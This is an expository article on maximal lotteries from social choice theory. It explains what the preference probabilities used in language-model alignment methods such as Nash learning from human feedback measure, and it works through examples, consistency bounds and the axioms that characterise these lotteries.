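# What preference probabilities measure: population shares, individual random choice and model estimates in maximal lotteries

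## The table of preference probabilities and the lottery computed from it

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision, a maximal lottery is a randomised choice that no other option or randomised choice beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984. Artificial intelligence researchers have since used it to compare language models and to train a language model on conflicting human judgments. In both cases the input is a table of numbers, such as 0.6 for "response A over response B". That 0.6 may be the share of a population that prefers A, how often one person chooses A over B, or a trained model's output. The lottery is calculated the same way in all three cases, so one can compute it without settling whose preferences, if anyone's,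 the table represents.

### From labels to margins

To produce one label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers collect these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of adjusting a language model to human judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes that some developers ask annotators to rank several responses and then break the ranking up into pairs. Leaderboards such as LMArena collect similar votes to rank models rather than single responses. The judge can also be another language model.

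Suppose annotators compared A with B fifty times and picked A thirty times. The entry for "A over B" is then 30/50, or 0.6, and the entry for "B over A" is 0.4. Each entry is a *preference probability*, whatever one takes it to measure. The *margin* of A over B is twice its preference probability minus one, here 0.2. It ranges from −1 (every label went to B) through 0 (a tie) to 1, and the margin of B over A has the opposite sign. The margin also equals wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, here (30 − 20)/50. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes margins from leaderboard votes this way and enters 0 for any pair that nobody has compared, so a zero in its table can mean either an even split or no information.

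In training, empty cells are normal because a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) fills them using a *preference model*, which is trained to take two responses to a prompt and output a preference probability for the pair.

### The game behind the lottery

Imagine two players who each name an option without knowing what the other will name. Whoever names x receives the margin of x over y from the player who names y (a negative margin means paying). One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Both have the same options and the same payoffs, which makes it symmetric. Either player may randomise. A *maximal lottery* is an optimal randomised strategy in this game, that is, a probability distribution p over the options whose expected margin against every distribution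 q is at least zero. With M(x, y) for the margin of x over y, the condition reads

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y) ≥ 0 for every q,

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. It is enough to check opponents who always name one and the same option, since the result against a mixture is an average of the results against its parts.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a distribution exists, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds one efficiently. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that the distribution is nearly always unique, in the sense that the electorates with more than one maximal lottery form a negligible set. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), there is exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two options.

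Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a training method introduced by Munos and colleagues, looks for the policy with the highest expected preference probability against its worst-case rival policy. A policy here is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The expected preference probability between two policies is one half plus half their expected margin, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. Halpern and colleagues state that the NLHF solution coincides with the maximal lottery for a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no regularisation. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves this for the case where the table contains population shares and indifferent people count half.

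Munos and colleagues regularise the game by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalised game has a unique solution, which generally differs from the unpenalised one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the unpenalised solution the "Minimax Winner", and others call it the "von Neumann winner".

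### When one option beats all the others

A *Condorcet winner* is an option with a positive margin against every other option. If there is such an option w, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. If a lottery puts any probability on other options, its expected margin against an opponent who always names w is negative, because the margin is 0 when the lottery draws w and negative otherwise. That lottery therefore fails the condition. Always naming w passes it, because w's margin is never below 0.

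This argument doesn't depend on the size of the winning margins. If there are only two options and A has a preference probability of 0.6, its margin is 0.2 and the lottery picks it every time. A model trained to this target would produce A in every answer, not in six out of ten. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, would pick A with probability 0.6. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* gives an example with 900 voters, of whom 300 rank the options 1-2-3, 300 rank them 1-3-2 and 300 rank them 2-3-1. Option 1 has a preference probability of 2/3 and a margin of 1/3 against each rival, so the lottery always picks it, even though a third of the voters rank it last.

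### The three-option cycle

The lottery randomises when there is no Condorcet winner. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which adding an option causes this. Two of three voters prefer a to b, so the lottery picks a with certainty. If a third option c is added, and one majority prefers b to c while another prefers c to a, the lottery becomes uniform. The probability of b rises from 0 to 1/3, although no voter has changed their preference between a and b.

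That example has equal margins all the way round. In general, let a beat b by α, b beat c by β and c beat a by γ, all three positive. The margins of the row option over the column option are

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | α | −γ |
| **b** | −α | 0 | β |
| **c** | γ | −β | 0 |

A maximal lottery must score at least zero against each option, which gives three conditions:

- against a: γ · p(c) ≥ α · p(b)
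- against b: α · p(a) ≥ β · p(c)
- against c: β · p(b) ≥ γ · p(a)

If one of the probabilities were zero, these conditions would force the other two to zero as well, and probabilities have to sum to one. So all three are positive. Now multiply the three left-hand sides together, and then the three right-hand sides. Both products equal αβγ · p(a) · p(b) · p(c), which leaves no room for any of the inequalities to be strict. Solving the three equations gives

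p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = β : γ : α.

Dividing each weight by α + β + γ turns it into a probability. When all margins are 1/3, every option gets probability 1/3, as in the three-voter example.

Each option's weight is the margin between the other two options. If a's margin over b grows, the extra probability goes to c, because naming a becomes more tempting and c defeats a.

Munos and colleagues solve an example with a preference cycle, which provides an independent check on the formula. Their population has three types of people, each with one firm preference. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Each type's entry for the other two pairs is 1/2. If the types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, the preference probability of y2 over y1 is 0.2 from type 1 plus half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.6, so the margin is 0.2. The other two contests each have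 a preference probability of 0.7 and a margin of 0.4. The formula gives 0.2 to y3, the option that is not in the contest with the small margin, and 0.4 to each of the other two. Munos and colleagues' general solution gives the same figures for these shares.

The size of each margin affects the lottery because the margins themselves are the payoffs. Kreweras and several later authors kept only the sign of each margin, so a victory with 51% counts the same as one with 99%. Under that variant, every three-option cycle gives each option a probability of one third.

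### Multiplying every margin by the same number

If every margin in the table shrinks to half its size, the expected margin of any lottery against any opponent also halves. What was at least zero stays at least zero, and the maximal lottery does not move. The same holds for any positive factor. In the three-option formula the factor appears in all the weights and cancels. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which every margin in the cycle is 0.6, and its lottery is the same uniform one that margins of 1/3 produce. (The invariance fails once the penalty of regularised NLHF enters. Halving the margins while leaving the penalty alone has the same effect as doubling the penalty.)

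But the factor has to be the same for every pair, and ordinary data handling can break this condition. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) defines the margin as a difference of vote counts. When every voter compares every pair, dividing by the number of voters doesn't change the lottery. Crowdsourced labels are spread less evenly across pairs. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which each winner collects 60% of the labels, but annotators compared a with b 1,000 times and each of the other pairs only 100 times. Fractions give three margins of 0.2 and a uniform lottery. Raw differences give margins of 200, 20 and 20, and the lottery then puts 5/6 of its probability on c, only because c was not in the pair compared most often.

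### Three readings of 0.6

Suppose the table has 0.6 for A over B. This can be read as a *majority share*, meaning that out of 100 people, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. Choosing A then goes against the settled view of 40 people. Anyone who is indifferent counts half for each side.

The number can also be the *choice probability* of one person. If we asked her ten times under the same conditions, and she didn't remember her earlier answers, she would pick A six times on average. Choosing A then doesn't disappoint a minority of 40 people. She may never have a stable preference for B and may just find the two responses close.

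A probability of 0.6 may also be the output of a preference model trained on labels from many people, who may never have seen this pair. The model may output 0.6 because people disagree about similar pairs, because the same person chooses differently at different times, or because the training data contain too little evidence to justify a probability further from 0.5.

Real data can reflect both disagreement between annotators and randomness in each annotator's choices. Most labels are single judgments from whichever annotator happened to get the comparison. The share of these labels that favor A over B estimates the *pooled probability*, the average of all the annotators' probabilities of choosing A. A pooled probability of 0.6 could come from 60 annotators who always pick A and 40 who always pick B, from 100 who each pick A with probability 0.6, or from a group in which half pick A 90%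 of the time and half pick it 30% of the time.

A reader also cannot tell from the lottery whether the table came from a population or from one inconsistent person. According to a lemma in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), any table of margins with rational entries is, up to a positive factor, the margin table of some electorate. Multiplying every margin by the same positive factor doesn't change the lottery, so for any such table from one person, some electorate has the same maximal lottery. For example, someone who picks a over b, b over c and c over a, each 60% of the time, produces three margins of 0.2. Three people with the fixed rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b produce three margins of 1/3. The lottery is uniform in both cases, but only in the second is there a disagreement between people for it to settle.

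### How papers slide between the readings

Munos and colleagues say that the preference probability can be thought of as the chance that "a randomly chosen human" prefers one response to the other. That is a population share, at least if each human has a fixed preference. In their three-type example, however, the probability is 0.6 even though only a fifth of the population firmly prefers y2. The entries of 1/2 for everybody else could mean indifference, a coin toss each time they are asked, or a type that is itself divided, and the table would look the same. The paper first uses 𝒫\* for the probability that a random human prefers a response, but later uses it for a model's estimate, as the heading of a table of verdicts from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model that stood in as the judge.

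Halpern and colleagues start from the same population share, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. When they discuss welfare, they write this quantity as an average of annotators' individual choice probabilities, each of which depends on how much better that annotator finds y. This definition is more general because, as they point out, it also covers deterministic annotators, but a reader who still has the first definition in mind will mistake randomness in individual annotators' choices for disagreement among annotators.

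Swamy and colleagues switch from individual randomness to population shares without saying so. They warn that, given "the inherent stochasticity of human preferences", training with a reward model (a model that gives each response a single score) often makes diversity collapse. They cite *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, a 2017 article by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva about randomness in individuals' choices. The example in the next sentence has no such randomness. Half the raters support each of two options, a small error tips the learned score towards one, and the trained policy then produces that option almost exclusively, "leaving half of the population unsatisfied".

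The complaint, like any argument for randomising out of fairness to a minority, applies only if the same raters are always in the minority. If every rater instead chose at random with equal probability, the table would hold the same 0.5, but a policy that always gave the same answer would not permanently disadvantage any group. About half the raters would pick the other option each time they were asked, but they would not be the same raters each time.

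Their experiments have the same ambiguity. To test robustness, Swamy and colleagues reverse the correct label with a fixed probability, independently for each comparison. They first say this captures some of the randomness in human preferences, and later describe the noisy labels as "representing annotator disagreements". Independent reversals match a rater who makes occasional mistakes, whereas raters who truly disagree would keep disagreeing in the same direction. An algorithm that receives one anonymous label at a time may be unable to distinguish the two, so the experiments fairly test whether training still works with noisy labels, but they cannot measure how well the resulting policy serves people who want different things.

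## Preference probability as the share of a population

When a preference probability is the share of a population, a value of 0.6 for A over B is the chance that a person drawn at random prefers A to B. Only the draw is random, because each person's preference is fixed.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, write this definition out for a population in which everyone has a strict ranking of all the responses. If σ(r) is the fraction of people whose ranking is r, then

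P(y ≻ y′) = the sum of σ(r) over all rankings r that place y above y′.

The same fractions determine every cell, so the cells constrain each other. As a result, some tables provably cannot be head counts of people with consistent rankings.

### From recorded choices to the lottery

Developers record which response an annotator picked, and some picks come from people who had no preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* covers this case. Its Theorem 1 is about the quantity

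P(a ≻ b) + ½ P(a ∼ b),

which is the share of people who prefer a to b plus half the share who are indifferent. The theorem states that the policy with the highest expected value of this quantity against its worst-case rival is the maximal lottery. The shares who prefer a, prefer b or are indifferent add up to one, so the margin P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a) equals twice the quantity above, minus one, and both lead to the same policy.

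A corollary extends this to recorded picks. If indifferent people are equally likely to pick either response, the chance that a randomly drawn person picks a equals the quantity in the theorem, so the lottery computed from picks is still the maximal lottery. Say that out of 100 people, 50 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 don't care. If those 20 are equally likely to pick A or B, A gets 60 picks on average and B gets 40. The expected margin is 0.2, the same as the difference between the 50% who prefer A and the 30% who prefer B. The paper argues that the assumption about indifferent people is reasonable as long as developers randomise the order of the two responses. An indifferent annotator who always clicks on the first response would then pick each one half the time.

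The corollary covers only noise from people who have no preference and toss a coin, although the paper presents it as evidence that the approach is robust to noisy data. The corollary doesn't cover people with a weak preference who answer inconsistently, such as someone who slightly prefers A but picks B three times out of ten.

The paper's experiments start from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and a prompt that asks for a favourite colour. The researchers invented populations whose members have fixed rankings of red, green and blue. To make each label, they drew two colours and one person at random and recorded which colour that person ranks higher. Each dataset has 2,048 labels. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method from Swamy and colleagues that is meant to produce the maximal lottery.

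In the first population, two people out of five rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue has a preference probability of 0.6 against both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner. The RLHF model nearly always answered red, which loses to blue but beats green unanimously, so its average preference probability is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for blue. The self-play model nearly always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both models chose blue. In a third population, where the three colours formed a cycle, the self-play model chose each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

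The simulated people never make mistakes. Each pair of colours received about 680 labels, enough to estimate a true share of 0.6 with a standard error of just under 0.02. The experiments show that training can find the maximal lottery of a population whose shares the researchers chose, but they provide no evidence that labels from real annotators measure population shares.

### Which guarantees are about voters

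Social choice theorists defend maximal lotteries by the properties they satisfy. One is Condorcet consistency, which requires that a Condorcet winner get probability 1. This property concerns only the options, and it follows from the signs of the margins, so it holds whatever the numbers in the table measure. Reading the numbers as population shares adds a reason to care about it, because a majority of people would then prefer the winner to any single rival.

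Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would each choose the lottery p, then p is also among the choices when they vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because margins, counted in votes, add up, so if p has an expected margin of at least zero against every option in each electorate, it also does in the combined one. Other lotteries may also become maximal when the electorates merge. For example, if three voters' rankings form a cycle and three other voters have exactly the reverse rankings, each trio's only maximal lottery is the uniform one. Together, the six voters tie on every pair, so every lottery is maximal.

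This property also explains why the payoff in the game should be the margin itself. Peter Fishburn's 1984 definition, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports, allowed any odd function of the margins, meaning one that changes sign when the margin does, such as the cube. In a cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the option outside the narrow contest gets probability 0.2 if we use the margins themselves and about 0.06 if we cube them. The cubed version still satisfies the composition property described below, but once there are enough options it violates population-consistency, an axiom about merging groups of voters. Anyone whose table doesn't count voters therefore needs some other reason to use the margins unchanged.

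Two more properties are about near-identical options. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, and we replace c with two paraphrases, c1 and c2, that every voter ranks next to each other. *Cloning-consistency* requires a and b to keep their probability of 1/3 each. *Composition-consistency* also requires the rule to divide the remaining third as it would if c1 and c2 were the only options. If 60% of voters prefer c1 to c2, the maximal lottery gives c1 the whole third.

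The definitions refer to voters' rankings, but equal margins for c1 and c2 against each outside option are enough for the result, because naming either one then earns the same payoff against that option. This condition depends only on the table, so the result holds however the probabilities are interpreted.

The condition has to hold exactly, because near-copies can change the lottery however close they are, as Halpern and colleagues point out. For example, if a and b are the only options and a beats b with a preference probability of 0.51, the lottery always picks a. Suppose we add a reworded version of a, called a′, and 51% of people prefer b to a′ while 60% prefer a′ to a. The three margins are then 0.02, 0.02 and 0.2, and the three-option formula raises b's probability from 0 to 5/6.

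*Participation* means that nobody does better by abstaining than by voting. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* lists it among the maximal lottery's properties, citing a 2019 article by Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer. To derive what participation requires, let p be the maximal lottery before a voter joins and q the one afterwards, with margins counted in votes.

- Before she joins, q cannot have a positive expected margin against p, because p is maximal.
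- After she joins, q has an expected margin of at least zero against p, because q is now maximal.
- The only difference between the two tables is her own vote, so her vote must contribute at least zero to q's margin against p.

If we draw one option from q and one from p, she is therefore at least as likely to prefer the one from q as the one from p. This guarantee applies to an individual, and it is meaningful only if the vote she adds expresses what she prefers.

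### The characterisation theorems

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proves that the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, composition-consistency and some background conditions, such as continuity, is the one that returns exactly the maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency and even cloning-consistency, but it fails composition-consistency. If c1 and c2 were the only options and 60% of voters preferred c1, random dictatorship would split the probability 60 to 40, so composition-consistency requires the same split between them in the larger contest. But in the larger contest, only the voters who rank c1 or c2 first affect the split. If they all prefer c1, c2 gets zero probability.

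That proof works with fractions of an electorate. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* extends it to finite numbers of voters and examines the background conditions. Only one of these conditions, faithfulness, depends on what a ranking means. It requires that if a single voter prefers x to y, the rule must not return y as its only choice. Without faithfulness, a rule that reverses every ballot and then computes the maximal lottery would satisfy all the other requirements. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible options. If the number of possible options is finite but at least five, some other rules satisfy both axioms, although every lottery they choose is approximately maximal.

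Maximal lotteries also follow from conditions like those in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow showed that only dictatorships both respect unanimous preferences and make the collective preference between two options depend only on how individuals compare those two. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid this result by allowing lotteries as outcomes and not requiring preferences to be transitive. If the rule must also treat all individuals alike, exactly one rule remains, and its most preferred outcomes are the maximal lotteries.

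Brandl and Brandt describe this rule using random draws. To compare lotteries p and q, they draw an option x from p, an option y from q and a person from the population. The group prefers p if the person is more likely to prefer x to y than y to x. For any given x and y, the probability that the person prefers x to y is the share of the population that does.

In one example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses heavily to A and C. The maximal lottery gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B, 2/3 to C and nothing to D, which matches the three-option formula. One can read these probabilities as a way of dividing the money.

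The theorem makes the strong assumption that each person compares lotteries by asking which is more likely to produce the option she likes better. Someone who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must be indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and D, even if she considers D a disaster. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for this way of comparing lotteries, and they prove that Arrow's conditions require it if people may rank the options in any order. If people instead maximise expected utility, the conditions can hold only when everyone sorts the options into two classes, good and bad. Pairwise labels contain no information on how annotators compare lotteries.

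### An electorate behind every table

Could a table be so odd that these guarantees break down? Formally, no. The lemma mentioned earlier guarantees an electorate for every table with rational entries, and a construction in the style of David McGarvey shows how to build one. To give a an advantage over b, and change nothing else, add two voters:

- The first ranks a, b, x1, x2, …, xk.
- The second ranks xk, …, x2, x1, a, b.

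Both voters prefer a to b but disagree on every other pair, so together they add two votes to a's margin over b and leave every other margin unchanged. Repeating this for each pair of alternatives, in proportion to the margin it should have, produces the whole table up to a positive factor. Since that factor doesn't affect the lottery, any maximal lottery computed from such a table is also a maximal lottery of this electorate and has all the properties above for it.

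But these voters are invented, and they may disagree with the annotators. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* credits Fishburn with showing that b gets probability zero whenever everyone prefers a to b. In one possible table, a beats b with a preference probability of 1, b beats c with 0.6 and c beats a with 0.6. The margins are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the lottery gives 1/7 to a, 1/7 to b and 5/7 to c. Option b has a positive probability even though every label comparing the two favoured a over b.

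This doesn't refute Fishburn's result. The construction needs five pairs of voters for a over b and one pair for each of the other two contests, 14 voters in all. Twelve of them prefer a to b and two prefer b to a. Fishburn's result covers only preferences that are unanimous among these 14 invented voters, so it doesn't apply to b here, even though all the annotators preferred a.

### A test that consistent people must pass

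That table has another peculiarity. Going round the cycle, its preference probabilities add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and no population of people with strict rankings can produce a sum above 2. Anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. She can therefore agree with at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". The sum of the three shares is the average number of statements that people agree with, so

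P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) + P(c ≻ a) ≤ 2.

By the same argument the sum is at least 1, because everyone agrees with at least one of the three. Allowing ties in the rankings and counting indifference as half doesn't change either bound.

Three values of 0.9 add up to 2.7, so they cannot be shares of consistent people, who each agree with at most two of the three statements. They could be shares of a population in which at least 70% of people have fixed but cyclic preferences and agree with all three, since 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. Maximal lotteries can handle such voters, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that population-consistency and composition-consistency still hold when individual preferences are intransitive. But a developer would need evidence to claim that most annotators have stable cyclic preferences.

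With three options, the two bounds are the only conditions a table has to meet. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) describes each strict ranking as a point whose three coordinates are 0 or 1. The six rankings occupy six of the eight corners of a cube, and the possible tables are the weighted averages of those six points. The other two corners represent the two directions of the cycle, and the bounds cut off exactly those corners.

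Larger tables have to satisfy the bounds for every set of three options and many other conditions. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, report that the complete list for eight options contains at least 488,602,996 inequalities, and that nobody has a complete list for more than seven. A developer can easily check all the three-option cycles and learn something from a failure, but a pass is only weak evidence that the table describes a population. Davis-Stober and colleagues apply the same algebra to a single decision maker whose ranking varies each time they are asked, so a table that passes may describe one person instead.

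### The three types of Munos and colleagues

The example Munos and colleagues use to argue that their method respects diversity is exactly at the limit of this test. Let w1, w2 and w3 be the three types' shares of the population. Each type has a firm preference on only one pair and an entry of 1/2 on the other two, so y2 is preferred to y1 with probability (1 + w1)/2, y1 to y3 with probability (1 + w2)/2, and y3 to y2 with probability (1 + w3)/2. Since the shares add up to one, these three probabilities always sum to 2.

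Nobody with a consistent ranking, even one with ties, could belong to these types. If type 1 ranked y1 equal to y3, and y3 equal to y2, she would also have to rank y1 equal to y2, but she prefers y2. Her preferences make sense if she only notices large differences. Suppose y2 is a little better for her than y3, and y3 is a little better than y1. Then only the gap between y2 and y1 is large enough for her to have a preference. Psychologists call this pattern a semiorder.

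A population with strict rankings can produce the same table. With shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The following population has them too:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | y2, y1, y3 |
| 40% | y1, y3, y2 |
| 30% | y3, y2, y1 |

In both cases the lottery gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.4 each and y3 a probability of 0.2. Each person in the original population has a firm view on only one pair, while everyone in this one has a firm view on all three pairs.

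Munos and colleagues prefer this lottery to the result of a reward model. Reward maximisation always produces y1 when type 1 is slightly rarer than the other two types and always produces y2 when type 1 is slightly more common, whereas the lottery's probabilities change smoothly with the shares. They also argue that the lottery fits the diversity of the population, since each type of person prefers one of the three responses.

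The probabilities change smoothly with the shares of the types, but each type's share goes to the response on which that type has no firm view. By the three-option formula, y3 gets w1, y2 gets w2 and y1 gets w3. If type 3 grows, the extra probability goes to y1, although type 3 favours y3 over y2. With shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, the lottery gives 0.8 to y1 and 0.1 to each of the others, so the model produces y2 and y3 equally often even though 80% of people prefer y3 to y2.

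A more direct kind of proportionality would give each response a probability that reflects how many people rank it first. Kim and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries don't guarantee even a weak version of this. Random dictatorship does, but no method can compute it from a table of preference probabilities, because different populations can produce the same table. Suppose half of one population ranks a, b, c and half ranks c, b, a, while half of another ranks b, a, c and half ranks c, a, b. Every entry is 0.5 in both tables, even though half the first population ranks a first and nobody in the second does.

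The table does limit the share of people who can rank y first. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so this share cannot exceed y's lowest preference probability. Kim and colleagues use such constraints to find which first-choice shares are compatible with a table, then build a policy from that set.

### Whose shares they are

Interpreting a preference probability as a share requires specifying a population and having annotators who represent it. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) explicitly take the population to be everyone who uses the language and treat each annotator as a random draw from it. They compare this to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Unlike the ox's weight, however, the share of people who prefer A depends on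 which people are included in the population.

Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. An annotator who follows this instruction forecasts other people's preferences instead of reporting her own, so she may correctly mark A as slightly better while preferring B herself. Averages of such labels estimate the population share only if annotators' forecasts are right on average.

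If annotators report their own preferences, the preference probabilities depend on who the annotators are. Suppose 80% of annotators come from a group that makes up only half of the users, and that 70% of this group and 20% of everyone else prefer A. The preference probability of A in the labels is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, but the share of users who prefer A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. With two options, the lottery from the labels therefore always picks A, while users' preferences would make it always pick B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls for representative samples for this reason, and warns that training could otherwise align a model with the wrong set of values. According to Halpern and colleagues, a learned preference model has to generalise from sampled annotators to a wider population, as well as to new prompts and new responses.

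The number of labels per person also matters, because a majority share counts each person once. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators produce half of all the labels. If those 10 all prefer A, and 30 of the other 90 do, then 40% of the annotators prefer A, but A gets about 67% of the labels. Developers can correct this by averaging each annotator's labels first, if they record who gave which label.

A representative pool of annotators can still produce a misleading table if different groups judge different pairs. Suppose a developer sends all comparisons of a with b to one country, b with c to a second and c with a to a third. Even if every annotator has a consistent ranking, 90% in the first country may prefer a to b, 90% in the second b to c and 90% in the third c to a. The table then contains the impossible cycle of three 0.9s, because its cells describe three populations. Assigning pairs to annotators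 at random prevents this.

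## Preference probability as one person's random choice

If one annotator produced every label, the table holds her choice probabilities, so a lottery over A and B can't be a compromise between groups of people. The lottery's value to her depends on why her answers vary.

### Mistakes, changing preferences and deliberate variation

A person may have a stable preference but make mistakes when she applies it. Each option has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is for her, and random noise changes both numbers before she compares them. Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this form in 1927, with normally distributed noise. In the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now the usual basis for reward models, the probability of picking A over B is a logistic function of A's utility minus B's. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule covers choices among more than two options.

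A person's preference may also change between occasions. In the models that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied in 1960, a person has a complete ranking each time she chooses, and she follows it without error, but the ranking varies at random.

A person may also vary her answers on purpose, for instance to hedge between two options when she can't decide which is better. Mark Machina suggested this in 1985.

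Some inconsistent answers don't come from any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they warn that people also answer when they have no opinion, and that some answers depend on wording or presentation order. Suppose an annotator without an opinion always picks the first response, and A comes first in 60% of the comparisons. Her preference probability for A is then recorded as 0.6, and if A and B are the only options, the maximal lottery always picks A.

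### A stable utility makes the lottery certain

Let u(A) and u(B) be the utilities and e(A) and e(B) the noise. She picks A when u(A) + e(A) is greater than u(B) + e(B), or equivalently when

e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

If the two noise terms are independent and have the same continuous distribution, swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution, so e(B) − e(A) is negative exactly half the time. When A has the higher utility, the right-hand side of the inequality is positive, so the inequality holds in all of those cases and also when the noise difference falls between zero and the right-hand side. With normal or logistic noise, the second case has a positive probability however small the utility gap is, so she picks A more than half the time.

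The same argument applies when the option with the highest utility is compared with any other option. The highest-utility option is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Swamy and colleagues similarly state that, in training, if a reward function explains the preferences, their Minimax Winner is the same as the optimal policy for that reward.

Suppose a person's utilities for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the noise in each comparison is logistic. They pick A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55. They pick A over C 73% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. The maximal lottery always picks A, although the person picks B over A 45% of the time.

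Under Luce's rule, her probability of choosing each option when she sees all three together is proportional to e raised to its utility. The weights are 2.72, 2.23 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.46 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.17 for C. If her departures from A are mistakes, a model that copies these probabilities also copies her mistakes. Its responses have an average utility of about 0.76 for her, compared with 1.0 if it always produced A.

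If the noise were ten times as large, she would pick A over B only 50.5% of the time, and Luce's rule would give the three options probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. How much she likes each option would not change, and the lottery would still always pick A.

### Someone who wants variety

Always suggesting the same dish is less obviously right for someone who asks for a dinner suggestion every evening. She may prefer pasta to curry on most evenings but not want pasta seven times a week. Each label records which dish she would pick on a single evening, not which sequence of dishes she would like, so a maximal lottery computed from these labels suggests pasta every time.

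A developer could include the diner's recent dinners in the prompt, so that her preference for curry on the day after pasta has its own entry. The developer could also ask her to compare whole weekly menus. If she prefers a varied menu to every other menu, the lottery picks it with certainty. Her wish for variety has to be part of the comparison, because a preference probability of 0.55 between two single dishes doesn't reveal it.

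Someone may also want to randomise a single decision. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), the manuscript of the 2017 article that Swamy and colleagues cite, reports an experiment that tested this by having 80 students choose between pairs of gambles. In one part, the students answered the same questions several times, far apart and without warning. In another, they answered each question three times in a row and knew this in advance. They were paid for only one randomly selected round from these parts, so they couldn't gain by building a portfolio of different gambles.

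When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, which fits all three explanations. But 71% also gave different answers when the repetitions came in a row, when they had little time to change their preferences and no new information. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomisation was the main cause. In their classification, 61% of the students fit only this explanation, while 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which is consistent with mistakes or changing preferences. Some questions also offered a computerised coin flip that cost one token, worth five cents, and 29% of the students paid for it at least once.

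The conclusion depends on a person's utilities staying fixed over three consecutive answers. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the data don't rule out a model in which utilities fluctuate even between consecutive answers to the same question. In a questionnaire, however, 79% of the students who had given different answers in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

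Later evidence is mixed. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran an experiment to separate the explanations and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice and only a small part to a preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, themselves describe deliberate randomisation as an additional cause, alongside mistakes and changing preferences.

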